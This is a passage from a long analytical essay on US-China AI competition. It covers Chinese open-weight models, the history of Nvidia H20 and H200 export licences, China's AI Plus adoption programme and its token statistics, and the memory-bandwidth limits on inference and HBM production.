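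The study separates the countries crudely, by time of day, counting forks made up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, in which hour 17 ends at 2 a.m. in Beijing and in the early afternoon in New York. The "Chinese" period therefore lasts 18 hours and includes the working day in Europe and India and the whole morning on the US east coast. If developers made forks evenly around the clock, a worldwide surge would look three times as large in the Chinese series as in the American one. The actual ratio is about twelve, so the longer period can't explain the whole difference, but developers in other countries might account for a good deal of the rise.

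The timing is also a problem, because DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the ban on high-bandwidth memory. Chinese developers who copied language-model projects that month may have been reacting to V3 rather than to the ban. Comparing language models with other software doesn't remove this effect, because such a release raises interest in language models in particular.

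Even a clean result wouldn't show why Moonshot or Alibaba decided to publish a model. A fork takes a few clicks and shows that a developer is interested in an open project. Jin and colleagues also note that both governments supported open-source AI before the main chip controls. China's "Internet Plus" strategy encouraged open and collaborative innovation in 2015, and its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 made open source part of national digital policy. The controls therefore can't have started this policy, though they may have strengthened it.

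The study also found a shift in research. It searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms connected with saving computation, in six areas such as model compression, memory use and running models on phones. For each area it calculated

(Chinese count − US count) − (the same difference in the third quarter of 2022)

The difference grew after the October 2022 controls, and Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that Chinese researchers put more emphasis on efficiency. But the formula uses numbers of papers rather than shares of each country's research. China's total output of AI papers was also growing quickly relative to the United States, which alone would widen the gap in nearly every area, including those unrelated to scarce chips. Comparing shares would be much more informative. The search terms also include "adapter", "distillation" and "quantization", which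 became common everywhere once language models grew large.

Jin and colleagues say only that the controls are "associated" with these changes. Their findings are consistent with the controls having encouraged open models, but also with Chinese developers having become enthusiastic about language models for other reasons. Separating the two explanations would require comparing Chinese labs that the controls affected to different degrees to see whether the harder-hit ones released more.

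### Who uses the Chinese models

Open models have spread well beyond China, although nobody can count their users reliably. Download counts can mislead because a company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, while an automated system may download the same file every night. Lambert calls the figures from Hugging Face very noisy, but he finds that almost every other measure of adoption follows the same trend, especially in comparisons between the United States and China. These measures include data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

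*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 models that others have derived from Qwen. The commission describes a feedback loop in which wide use produces improvements that attract more users. Jin and colleagues tested part of this idea by comparing 189 official US and Chinese models with 1,792 versions that outsiders had trained further. The best of the outsiders' versions repeatedly matched or beat the official models on standard tests, most clearly among small models. But picking the best of so many versions favours the outsiders, since some will do well by luck or because their makers trained them for the test.

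In the same data, Qwen led at some model sizes and trailed at others. Outsiders had made 207 versions of a small Qwen model and 55 of a similar Llama model. For a somewhat larger pair, they had made 33 versions of Qwen's model and 287 of Llama's. Lambert also found that Qwen does poorly against other open models at the largest sizes. Its lead in downloads comes from models that people can run on modest hardware.

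American companies also use Chinese models. *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026), an opinion piece from the Washington think tank CNAS, names Airbnb and Coinbase among the users and argues that the models undermine American investment, partly through theft. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at US companies regularly mention Chinese models in their papers, with only a modest preference for American ones.

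They found almost no mention of Qwen or DeepSeek in US patents and patent applications, although Llama, ChatGPT and Claude appear often. They suspect that company lawyers prefer not to name Chinese technology in legal documents, and that the patents therefore understate how much American businesses use it. Publication delays are a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so one that mentioned R1 and was filed in the month of its release would not have become public until the summer of 2026. Llama and ChatGPT were released about two years before R1, so applications that mention them have had more time to be published.

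Lambert expects most people outside the richest countries to use either free chatbots such as ChatGPT or open models, which suit businesses better. Governments that want AI under their own control also have a reason to choose open weights, because no foreign company can cut off a model that already runs on their machines. Lambert observes that many companies set up an open model once and never replace it, so a model that works well enough may stay in use for years.

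### Exceptions on both sides

Some US companies still release open models. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Google publishes the Gemma family, and the start-up Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, with open weights in July 2026. OpenAI and Google reserve their strongest models for paying customers, so their open releases compete with Chinese models without giving away the models that earn the most.

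Unlike the US labs that sell access to their models, Nvidia earns its money from chips. It publishes the Nemotron models, and a company that runs a free model on its own servers has to buy or rent chips. In 2026, Nvidia and other technology companies argued in a public letter that American leadership in AI also depends on widely used open models. The US Department of Energy started a programme for open models in science the same year.

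*Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends more US support for open models, adjusted export controls and incentives for companies to use permissive licences. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism" (quoted in Krywko). Interconnects expects the United States to regain ground slowly from early 2027 and considers Gemma 4 already a great success.

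Some Chinese companies keep models closed. ByteDance keeps the main models behind Doubao, its popular chatbot, closed, and Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only as a hosted service. All 17 Chinese models in RedMonk's comparison were available for download, but the comparison did not include models like these. Alibaba has since released Qwen 3.8, an open model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

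The Chinese government may add to the exceptions. Hsu (2026), writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites reports that officials have met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to some of their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Cheung and Wang see a tiered system emerging, in which companies could release basic models freely, the government would review the security of frontier models, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China. Such rules might prevent a Chinese lab from releasing the weights of a model as strong as the best American ones.

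## April 2025 to November 2026: Nvidia's sales to China

Chinese labs' supply of chips depends on both the US and Chinese governments. Since April 2025 the United States has blocked Nvidia's H20, allowed it again and then allowed the much faster H200, while China has discouraged or restricted purchases of both. By November 2026 Nvidia had licences to sell hundreds of thousands of H200s to Chinese companies, but few of the chips had reached mainland China.

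### The H20, blocked and allowed again

The H20, which is slow at arithmetic but reads memory quickly, needed no licence under the 2023 rule. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed one, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The government said it was worried the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and supplies it could no longer use.

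Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD* dates the reversal to three months later. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, tied it to a trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. He also argued that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, but withhold the best ones. In August Nvidia and its US competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales to China. The agreement was legally awkward because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

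By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. On 31 July China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, after members of the US Congress proposed making exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

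### The truce and the H200

On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year trade truce, which began on 10 November. The United States suspended its new rule on subsidiaries of Entity List companies. China suspended its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are metals used in electronics. It had imposed that ban the day after the US ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Both sides also reduced tariffs.

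The US government's summary of the terms did not mention exports of AI chips, but in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25% cut. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for this for months. Allowing H200 sales was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales. The H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's, so China could now buy a chip good for training as well as inference. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

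### The January 2026 rule and the 25% charge

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. According to *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well within these limits, while AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s.

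An exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from them. It may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip, such as the H200, as it has shipped for use in the United States. It may not sell to military users, and the Chinese buyer must keep them from using the chips remotely.

The supply condition mattered because memory was scarce. Bloomberg Law's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, expected the DRAM shortage to limit the number of licences. An H200 contains six stacks of HBM and a Blackwell chip contains eight, so the memory in four H200s could instead go into three Blackwells for American data centres. If memory limits production, almost any large sale to China leaves fewer chips for US customers,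 and a strict official could refuse nearly all such sales.

BIS was not that strict. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The memory shortage may have reduced the number of licences, but BIS still granted many, and those granted by May covered chips containing at least 5.3 million HBM stacks.

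The government collects its 25% as an import tariff. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but case-by-case review applies only to chips exported directly from the United States, and an independent American laboratory has to test each shipment in the United States. The chips therefore enter the country, the importer pays the tariff, and the exporter sends them on to China. Chips that stay in US data centres are exempt. This arrangement avoids the constitutional problem with the 15% deal, at least in form, because the tax falls on an import. Nvidia later reported a quarter's sales of $2.4 billion, on which the tariff would be about $600 million if customs valued the chips at their sale price.

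### Licences without deliveries

On 19 November 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast published the usually confidential records of the approvals (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The released tables, dated 11 May, mark the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped".

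Little had changed by 14 July, when Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that he was including exports to Hong Kong.

The Chinese government had become the main obstacle to Nvidia's sales. In July The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total. It also reported that officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips for inference where possible. In August ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries, which were approved case by case. But James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*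 that each company had to keep most of its US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China.

The two governments' rules left few places to put the H200s. BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the chips for a subsidiary in a third country. Hong Kong satisfied both sets of rules because it counts as part of China under US export law but lies outside the mainland. But Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out that Hong Kong can't power them all. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need 420 megawatts before cooling.

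About that many were there by November, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| US companies applied to sell (Nvidia and AMD) | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved by May 2026 (Nvidia and AMD) | 879,868 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 (H200) | about 600,000 |
| Beijing reportedly willing to admit, July 2026 (H200) | fewer than 200,000 |
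| Received by each of several large internet companies (H200) | about 10,000 |

The estimate of 600,000 chips for Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded the sale of most of the chips, or many of them had come by other routes, or the estimate is too high.

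On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. One plausible reason is that Beijing's restrictions kept customers from importing the chips, and another is pressure in the United States. Huang had resigned the week before, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* describes greater scrutiny of the company's Chinese sales after reports that he had a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. BIS had also just issued a rule on Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate about Nvidia's exports on 17 December, according to Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*.

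### When the truce ran out

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but the US and China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the extension in September, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, and said that the two governments were exploring a bigger deal, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

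Each government then extended the suspension of its own measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the subsidiaries rule on hold until 10 January. The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) reports that China did the same for an additional 24% tariff on US goods, some controls on critical minerals, and restrictions on 27 US companies. China also extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony from 27 November to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

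The truce seems to have restrained US controls well beyond its written terms. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to its export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. He accused Trump of turning export controls into a "bargaining chip". Reuters reported in June that the department was holding off on listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid a confrontation with Beijing.

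### Sell or withhold?

People who favour selling argue that it keeps China dependent on the United States. Chinese engineers who train models on Nvidia's chips write their software for Nvidia's tools, which makes it hard to switch. Supporters also argue, as critics of the 2022 controls did, that lost sales leave US companies less to spend on research and help China build its own chip industry. Huang said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Trump administration also argues that the chips on offer are generations behind the newest ones, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

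Demand in China supports the first part of this argument. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list prices. They would be unlikely to do this if they had good domestic alternatives.

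Opponents of the sales can cite the same evidence. They hold that Chinese labs lack computing power more than anything else and that the United States shouldn't supply it. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 in January 2026 for a bill to restrict such exports. Mast, who wrote the bill, called the chips "the cutting edge of warfare" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) and objected that the buyers included Chinese military companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Both are on a Pentagon list of alleged military companies, though Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences.

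The military claim is harder to assess than the one about computing power. DeepSeek needed about 54 days for the main training of V3 on 2,048 H800s. The H200 calculates at the same speed, so a company with 10,000 of them could repeat that run in about 11 days at the same efficiency. Even the small deliveries that Beijing allowed are therefore useful to a lab. The H200's age is not very reassuring either, because Nvidia's newer B200, a Blackwell chip, calculates a little more than twice as fast, and a buyer can make up much of that difference with more H200s and more electricity.

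Beijing's refusals are awkward for both sides, but I think more so for those who want to sell.

Their argument depends on Chinese companies deciding what to buy. The companies do want Nvidia's chips, but the Chinese government overrules them when it sees dependence as a risk. It allows H200s in for training and steers inference to domestic processors. This gets it American chips for the work that Chinese ones do worst, and keeps a large protected market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Sales on those terms help Chinese labs without taking many customers away from Chinese chipmakers.

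Opponents of sales have to explain why a government that wants to catch up in AI would leave 600,000 good chips in a warehouse. Beijing may consider the shortage tolerable, or expect companies to get by with weaker cards, smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad. It may also accept slower progress now in exchange for a chip industry that Washington can't cut off. Prices on the unofficial market suggest that the chips would still help a lot. But with those chips left unused, a US ban on the H200 would have denied China fewer chips in 2026 than the number of licences implies.

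Beijing's refusals also make it harder to argue that US controls caused China's strategy. Part of the 2026 shortage was Beijing's own choice, since BIS had approved far more chips than China let in. But US policy had given Beijing good reason to distrust the supply. Washington blocked the H20 with almost no warning and allowed it again three months later, and the licensed H200s stopped coming within months of the first deliveries. A Chinese company that had planned its data centres around either chip would have had to change its plans.

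## From August 2025: China's plan for AI across the economy

The Chinese government steers companies towards domestic chips for running finished models, and since August 2025 it has also asked the whole country to run far more of these models under a programme called AI Plus. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the programme in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), addressed to provincial governments and national ministries.

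### What the State Council asked for

The State Council named six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. Industry includes farming and services as well as factories. Livelihoods covers work, schools, health and elder care, with proposals such as virtual teachers and assisted diagnosis. Governance includes city planning, public tenders, policing, pollution monitoring and national security.

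The State Council's main numerical targets are for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, the council expects China to have "fully entered" a smart economy and society.

The passage that sets these targets does not define the rate, which could be a share of people, households, companies or devices sold. Elsewhere the State Council lists the devices it means: AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, smart home appliances and wearables. The target sentence in the State Council's Chinese text (2025) also contains a word meaning "and so on", so other applications can count. Someone who buys a new phone with a built-in assistant might therefore count as an adopter without ever using the assistant. On that reading, China could get most of the way to 90% as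 people replace their phones.

The State Council is more specific about open source, where it wants communities that collect models, tools and datasets, and projects with international influence. It encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source contributions and to count those contributions in academics' careers. Under global cooperation, it promises to help developing countries build up AI and to push for open-source technology, and open-weight models suit both purposes.

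The State Council sought to develop computing power alongside AI adoption. The same document supports work on AI chips, "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, more efficient training and inference, and a national network that moves computing to western China, where land and electricity are cheap.

### How local governments and ministries carry it out

Chongqing, a city of more than 30 million people in the south-west, set faster targets. The Chongqing government office's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), an action plan from December 2025, sets targets for the penetration rate of above 70% by 2026 and above 80% by 2027. The city's longer plan of July 2026, the Chongqing government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the national target of 90% for 2030. Its table of 13 indicators has a column for 2025 levels, but the entry for the penetration rate is only a dash, so the targets have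 no stated starting point. The city still has to build its system for monitoring such indicators.

Chongqing marks 11 of the 13 targets, including the one for adoption, as expectations. The other two are binding and require that at most 5% of training data contain illegal information and that at least 90% of model output pass inspection.

The city also gives companies "computing vouchers" to subsidise renting computing power for training and running models. It is considering "token vouchers" and wants to charge for some services by the token. Vouchers make computing cheaper for the companies that receive them but don't add chips, so if supply can't grow quickly, they mostly change who gets to use the existing supply. Chongqing plans to expand supply from 30,000 to 150,000 petaflops by 2030. A petaflops is a million billion operations per second, roughly the output of one H100 if the city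 counts 16-bit operations. Some of the capacity will be in Xinjiang, far to the north-west.

Other provinces have their own versions. Jiangsu, on the east coast, lists 61 "token factories", operating centres and "token supermarkets", according to TMTPost's *截至10月底江苏月度词元调用量超450万亿*.

National ministries have added plans for particular industries. Eight agencies, led by the industry ministry (MIIT), issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). One of them, SASAC, supervises the central government's state-owned companies, so Beijing can directly press large firms to adopt AI. The plan also calls for 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In September 2026 MIIT published a plan for software. According to the People's Daily's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026), the plan supports counting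 open-source contributions when universities and companies evaluate researchers. In the same article, the deputy head of one of the ministry's institutes says that affordable computing, good datasets and technical standards are not yet firmly in place.

China's legislature approved the country's 15th five-year plan on 12 March 2026. It covers the period to 2030 and guides the government's other economic and technology policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that the plan puts more weight than the previous one on combining digital technology with AI. The consultancy Kreab notes in its *Weekly China Insight* (2026) that computing power got its own chapter and that the plan mentions AI far more often than integrated circuits. Kreab sees a shift from judging success mainly by self-sufficiency in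 chips to pursuing wide deployment. Word counts are weak evidence for this, since any economic plan written in 2026 would mention AI more often than one written in 2021.

### Users, factories and public services

The best figures on public use of generative AI in China come from CNNIC, the state agency for internet statistics. It has surveyed internet use since 1997 and now reports twice a year, according to its *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026). It counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). That was 2.4 times as many as a year earlier. By mid-2026 the number had passed 700 million and the share 50%, according to IT Home's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至6月日均词元调用量超175万亿* (2026).

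Many of these people probably use AI only occasionally. Huxiu's *别再问追没追上* (2026), a commentary on the gap between Chinese and US models, cites market data putting Doubao, the most popular Chinese chatbot, at 155 million weekly users and DeepSeek at 82 million.

The most widely quoted figure for companies' use of AI is an official claim. Wang Weiming, chief engineer of the industry ministry, said that more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) use AI, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). A survey by the market research company IDC found that over 60% of leading Chinese companies had begun to build generative AI into core work such as research, customer service and marketing. More than 30% of those companies said they could not control what it cost them. IDC's survey is independent of the ministry,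 but its results for leading companies are a poor guide to ordinary ones.

Results are harder to find than adoption rates. Wang said that AI systems are more than six times as efficient as human inspectors at checking products for tiny defects, and that AI models had shortened preclinical research on some new drugs by 40%. He named no factory and did not say how many defects the systems missed, so nobody can check the first figure or tell how typical it is. Factories can also do this inspection with image-recognition models, which are much smaller than large language models and use technology older than ChatGPT, so success there is little evidence of the new models' value.

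Official reports on factories mostly count sites. The ministry lists more than 56,000 basic smart factories, 9,000 advanced ones, 500 in a higher "excellence" class and 15 in the top class. A company can earn a grade by installing equipment, whether or not its costs fall.

Public services have the same problem. *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a report by Peking University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, describes government AI agents as moving from trials to large-scale use. Chongqing plans AI projects in 30 hospitals, 50 schools and 15 nursing homes, and is developing a health agent that helps doctors make decisions about particular diseases. But none of the 13 indicators in the city's plan measures whether patients wait less or get better diagnoses, so the city could meet all of them even if doctors ignored the software.

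### 175 trillion tokens a day, or 500 trillion

Chinese officials increasingly measure AI use by tokens. In early 2024, models in China processed about 100 billion a day. By March 2026 the number had passed 140 trillion, as Jiang (2026) reports in *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference*.

There are two official figures for daily token use in June 2026. CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry, puts the total above 175 trillion, according to IT Home. The People's Daily and TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) put it above 500 trillion. The figures are so far apart that they probably measure different things. One may include tokens that technology companies process for their own products, while the other includes only those that customers pay for.

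Other figures fit the lower count better, but they aren't conclusive. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) gives a forecast that averages 274 trillion tokens a day over the year. If usage had reached 500 trillion a day in June and stayed there, the second half of the year would account for 92 quadrillion. That would leave only 44 trillion a day for the first half, far less than the 140 trillion reported for March. Jiangsu processed about 450 trillion tokens in October, or 14.5 trillion a day. That is 8% of 175 trillion but only 3% of 500 trillion, and the province has about 6% of China's people and a larger share of its economy. However, Jiangsu may count only tokens processed in its own data centres.

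Even the lower total is 125,000 tokens a day for every person in China, far more than people could read or write. Most of it must come from software, including agents that reread long documents and their own earlier steps. Token counts therefore exaggerate the growth in useful work. Data services' electricity use is harder to inflate, and it rose by a little over 40% in a year, according to CCTV Finance's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026). More efficient models and better chips explain part of the gap between token growth and electricity growth, and the data centres also do much work unrelated to AI.

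### The United States for comparison

The available US figures are older. A survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025. CNNIC's 42.8% for that December is a share of China's whole population, including small children and the very old, so it can't be compared directly with the US figure. As a share of internet users, the Chinese figure is 54%. Public use was thus roughly level in the two countries at the end of 2025, though the two percentages don't cover exactly the same groups.

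The figures for companies don't show that Chinese firms use AI more than American ones, although the Chinese figure is much higher. In the summer of 2025, between 9% and 10% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The ministry's figure for larger Chinese manufacturers in 2026 was 30%. But the Census Bureau surveys firms of every size, including small shops and restaurants, and asks about only two weeks. The Chinese figure is a year newer, leaves out small firms and may count a single inspection camera as AI use.

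### Did the chip controls push China towards adoption?

They plausibly could have, because training a frontier model takes thousands of well-connected chips, while a hospital or bank needs only a few to run an existing model. A country short of good chips therefore loses more at the frontier than in everyday use. Everyday use also gets cheaper quickly. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the one behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A factory that needs a model only to sort customer complaints loses little by using one a year behind the best.

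But the Chinese government had run this kind of programme before the United States restricted any AI chips. Its Internet Plus strategy of 2015 also asked officials to spread a general-purpose technology through existing industries, from farming to finance. Jin and colleagues point out that the two previous five-year plans had already made technological self-reliance a national priority. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of expert comments, notes that the 2026 plan is the first since the chip controls but that China's high-tech ambitions go back decades.

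The timing fits both explanations. The phrase "AI Plus" first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2024, according to the research institute of the state broadcaster, 中央广播电视总台研究院. That was after both the October 2022 controls and the release of ChatGPT less than two months later. Internet Plus gave the government an obvious model for responding to ChatGPT, with or without a chip ban. The United States, which faces no chip shortage imposed from abroad, also made faster adoption an aim of its AI Action Plan in July 2025.

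The controls more plausibly affected how China carries out the programme. Officials have more reason to favour efficient models and Chinese chips when they can't rely on Nvidia, and a shortage of computing makes vouchers more valuable. The controls may also have given adoption a higher priority. A shift of money or chips from training to deployment after each new control would be evidence of this, but the public plans don't show one, and the State Council asked for more of both training and deployment.

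### Wide use needs memory too

The argument that adoption suits a country short of chips also has a technical weakness. Wide use requires a lot of inference, and how fast a chip generates text depends mainly on its memory bandwidth. The December 2024 ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) therefore limits adoption as well as training.

Token counts normally include both what a model reads and what it writes. For a rough calculation, suppose that models in China process 175 trillion tokens a day, write a tenth of them, and all resemble the 30-billion-parameter example used earlier. An H100 can read about 33,000 tokens per second in prompts of 8,192 tokens, but can write only 2,540 per second for sixty users with conversations of that length. Writing one token therefore takes as much chip time as reading 13, so about 60% of the chips would be busy writing.

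The number of chips needed for the writing depends heavily on the length of the conversations:

| Conversation length | Cache per token | Written per second by one H100 | H100s needed for 17.5 trillion written tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 100 KB | 2,540 | 80,000 |
| 131,072 tokens | 100 KB | 145 | 1.4 million |
| 131,072 tokens | 5 KB | 3,190 | 64,000 |

*Upper limits from memory bandwidth, with every chip busy all day.*

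Memory is not a major obstacle in short conversations. But if every conversation were as long as agents' conversations often are, the same volume of text would require 1.4 million chips with 7 million HBM stacks, more than half the stacks that Chinese companies stockpiled before the ban. Providers can use fewer chips by splitting a model across several of them, so that its weights take up less memory on each. With eight H100s working together, each would generate about 240 tokens per second, and the total would fall to about 830,000 chips, still ten times as many as short conversations require.

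The last row assumes that the model could compress its cache as far as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, to about 5 GB per million tokens. This would remove the whole penalty for long conversations, so efficient attention is a large part of the answer. But it shrinks only the cache, and V4-Pro's weights alone take up 800 GB even at half a byte per parameter, which is the memory of ten H100s.

Growth in use can also offset the saving. Chinese token use has doubled in less than three months on average since early 2024, a pace that would offset a twentyfold saving in about a year. The lower official count rose by only a quarter between March and June 2026, and at that pace the saving would last more than three years.

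Small models don't need HBM. They can run on phones, cars and ordinary graphics cards, which use cheaper memory and make up many of the devices that AI Plus counts. Huxiu collects reports from people who run a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, with only 3 billion parameters active per token, on graphics cards with 8 or 12 GB of memory. On the 12 GB card, the model generated about 12 tokens per second, which is slow but usable for one person.

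The memory problem returns on long tasks. One user gave a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model a programming job that a Claude model had completed, on a computer with 32 GB of memory. With a context window of 32,000 tokens, the model had to summarise its earlier work and lost information, including which folder it was working in. It finished the job only when the user raised the window to 128,000 tokens. This is a single anecdote, but Huxiu finds the same pattern in many users' reports, with small Chinese models doing well on short tasks and becoming unreliable on long ones.

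Better scheduling helps too. Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* describes Mooncake, a Chinese system in which one group of chips reads prompts and passes the results to another group, which writes the responses. Chips that do both have to keep interrupting one job for the other. Separating the jobs let the same hardware serve 75% more requests and raised its throughput on long texts more than fivefold. Operators could also assign the writing to chips with fast memory and slow arithmetic, such as the H20. After that change, though, further growth requires more memory. Yicai reports that China can't expand its AI computing capacity quickly, a limit Moonshot had already reached in July.

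The official statistics on computing power don't show this limit. The industry ministry put China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, and CCTV Finance reported 2,450 by the end of July. An exaflops is a quintillion arithmetic operations per second, so these figures measure calculation speed, not memory bandwidth.

Beijing's import policy makes the shortage worse. The Chinese chips that officials favour for inference need scarce HBM, while the H200s they keep out already contain it. If the estimate of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong warehouses is right, 3.6 million HBM stacks are sitting there unused.

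## 2026: memory and AI chips made in China

Chinese factories still make very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, the country's largest maker of DRAM, reportedly began mass production of HBM3E in November 2026, about two years after its South Korean competitors. Most of the HBM3E it makes is unusable.

### Why HBM stacks fail

An HBM factory etches thousands of holes into each DRAM die, lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper to make vertical connections. It then removes silicon from the back of the wafer until the copper is exposed, which leaves the wafer thinner than a sheet of paper and easy to warp or crack. Finally, it stacks and bonds the dies, each of which must line up with the one below at every connection. *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), an article on the small Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, gives 3,000 connections per layer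 for CXMT's eight-die stack, or 24,000 in all.

The factory can test dies and throw out bad ones before stacking, but it can't take a finished stack apart to replace a layer. If every layer has the same chance of success,

share of stacks that work = (success rate per layer)^(number of layers)

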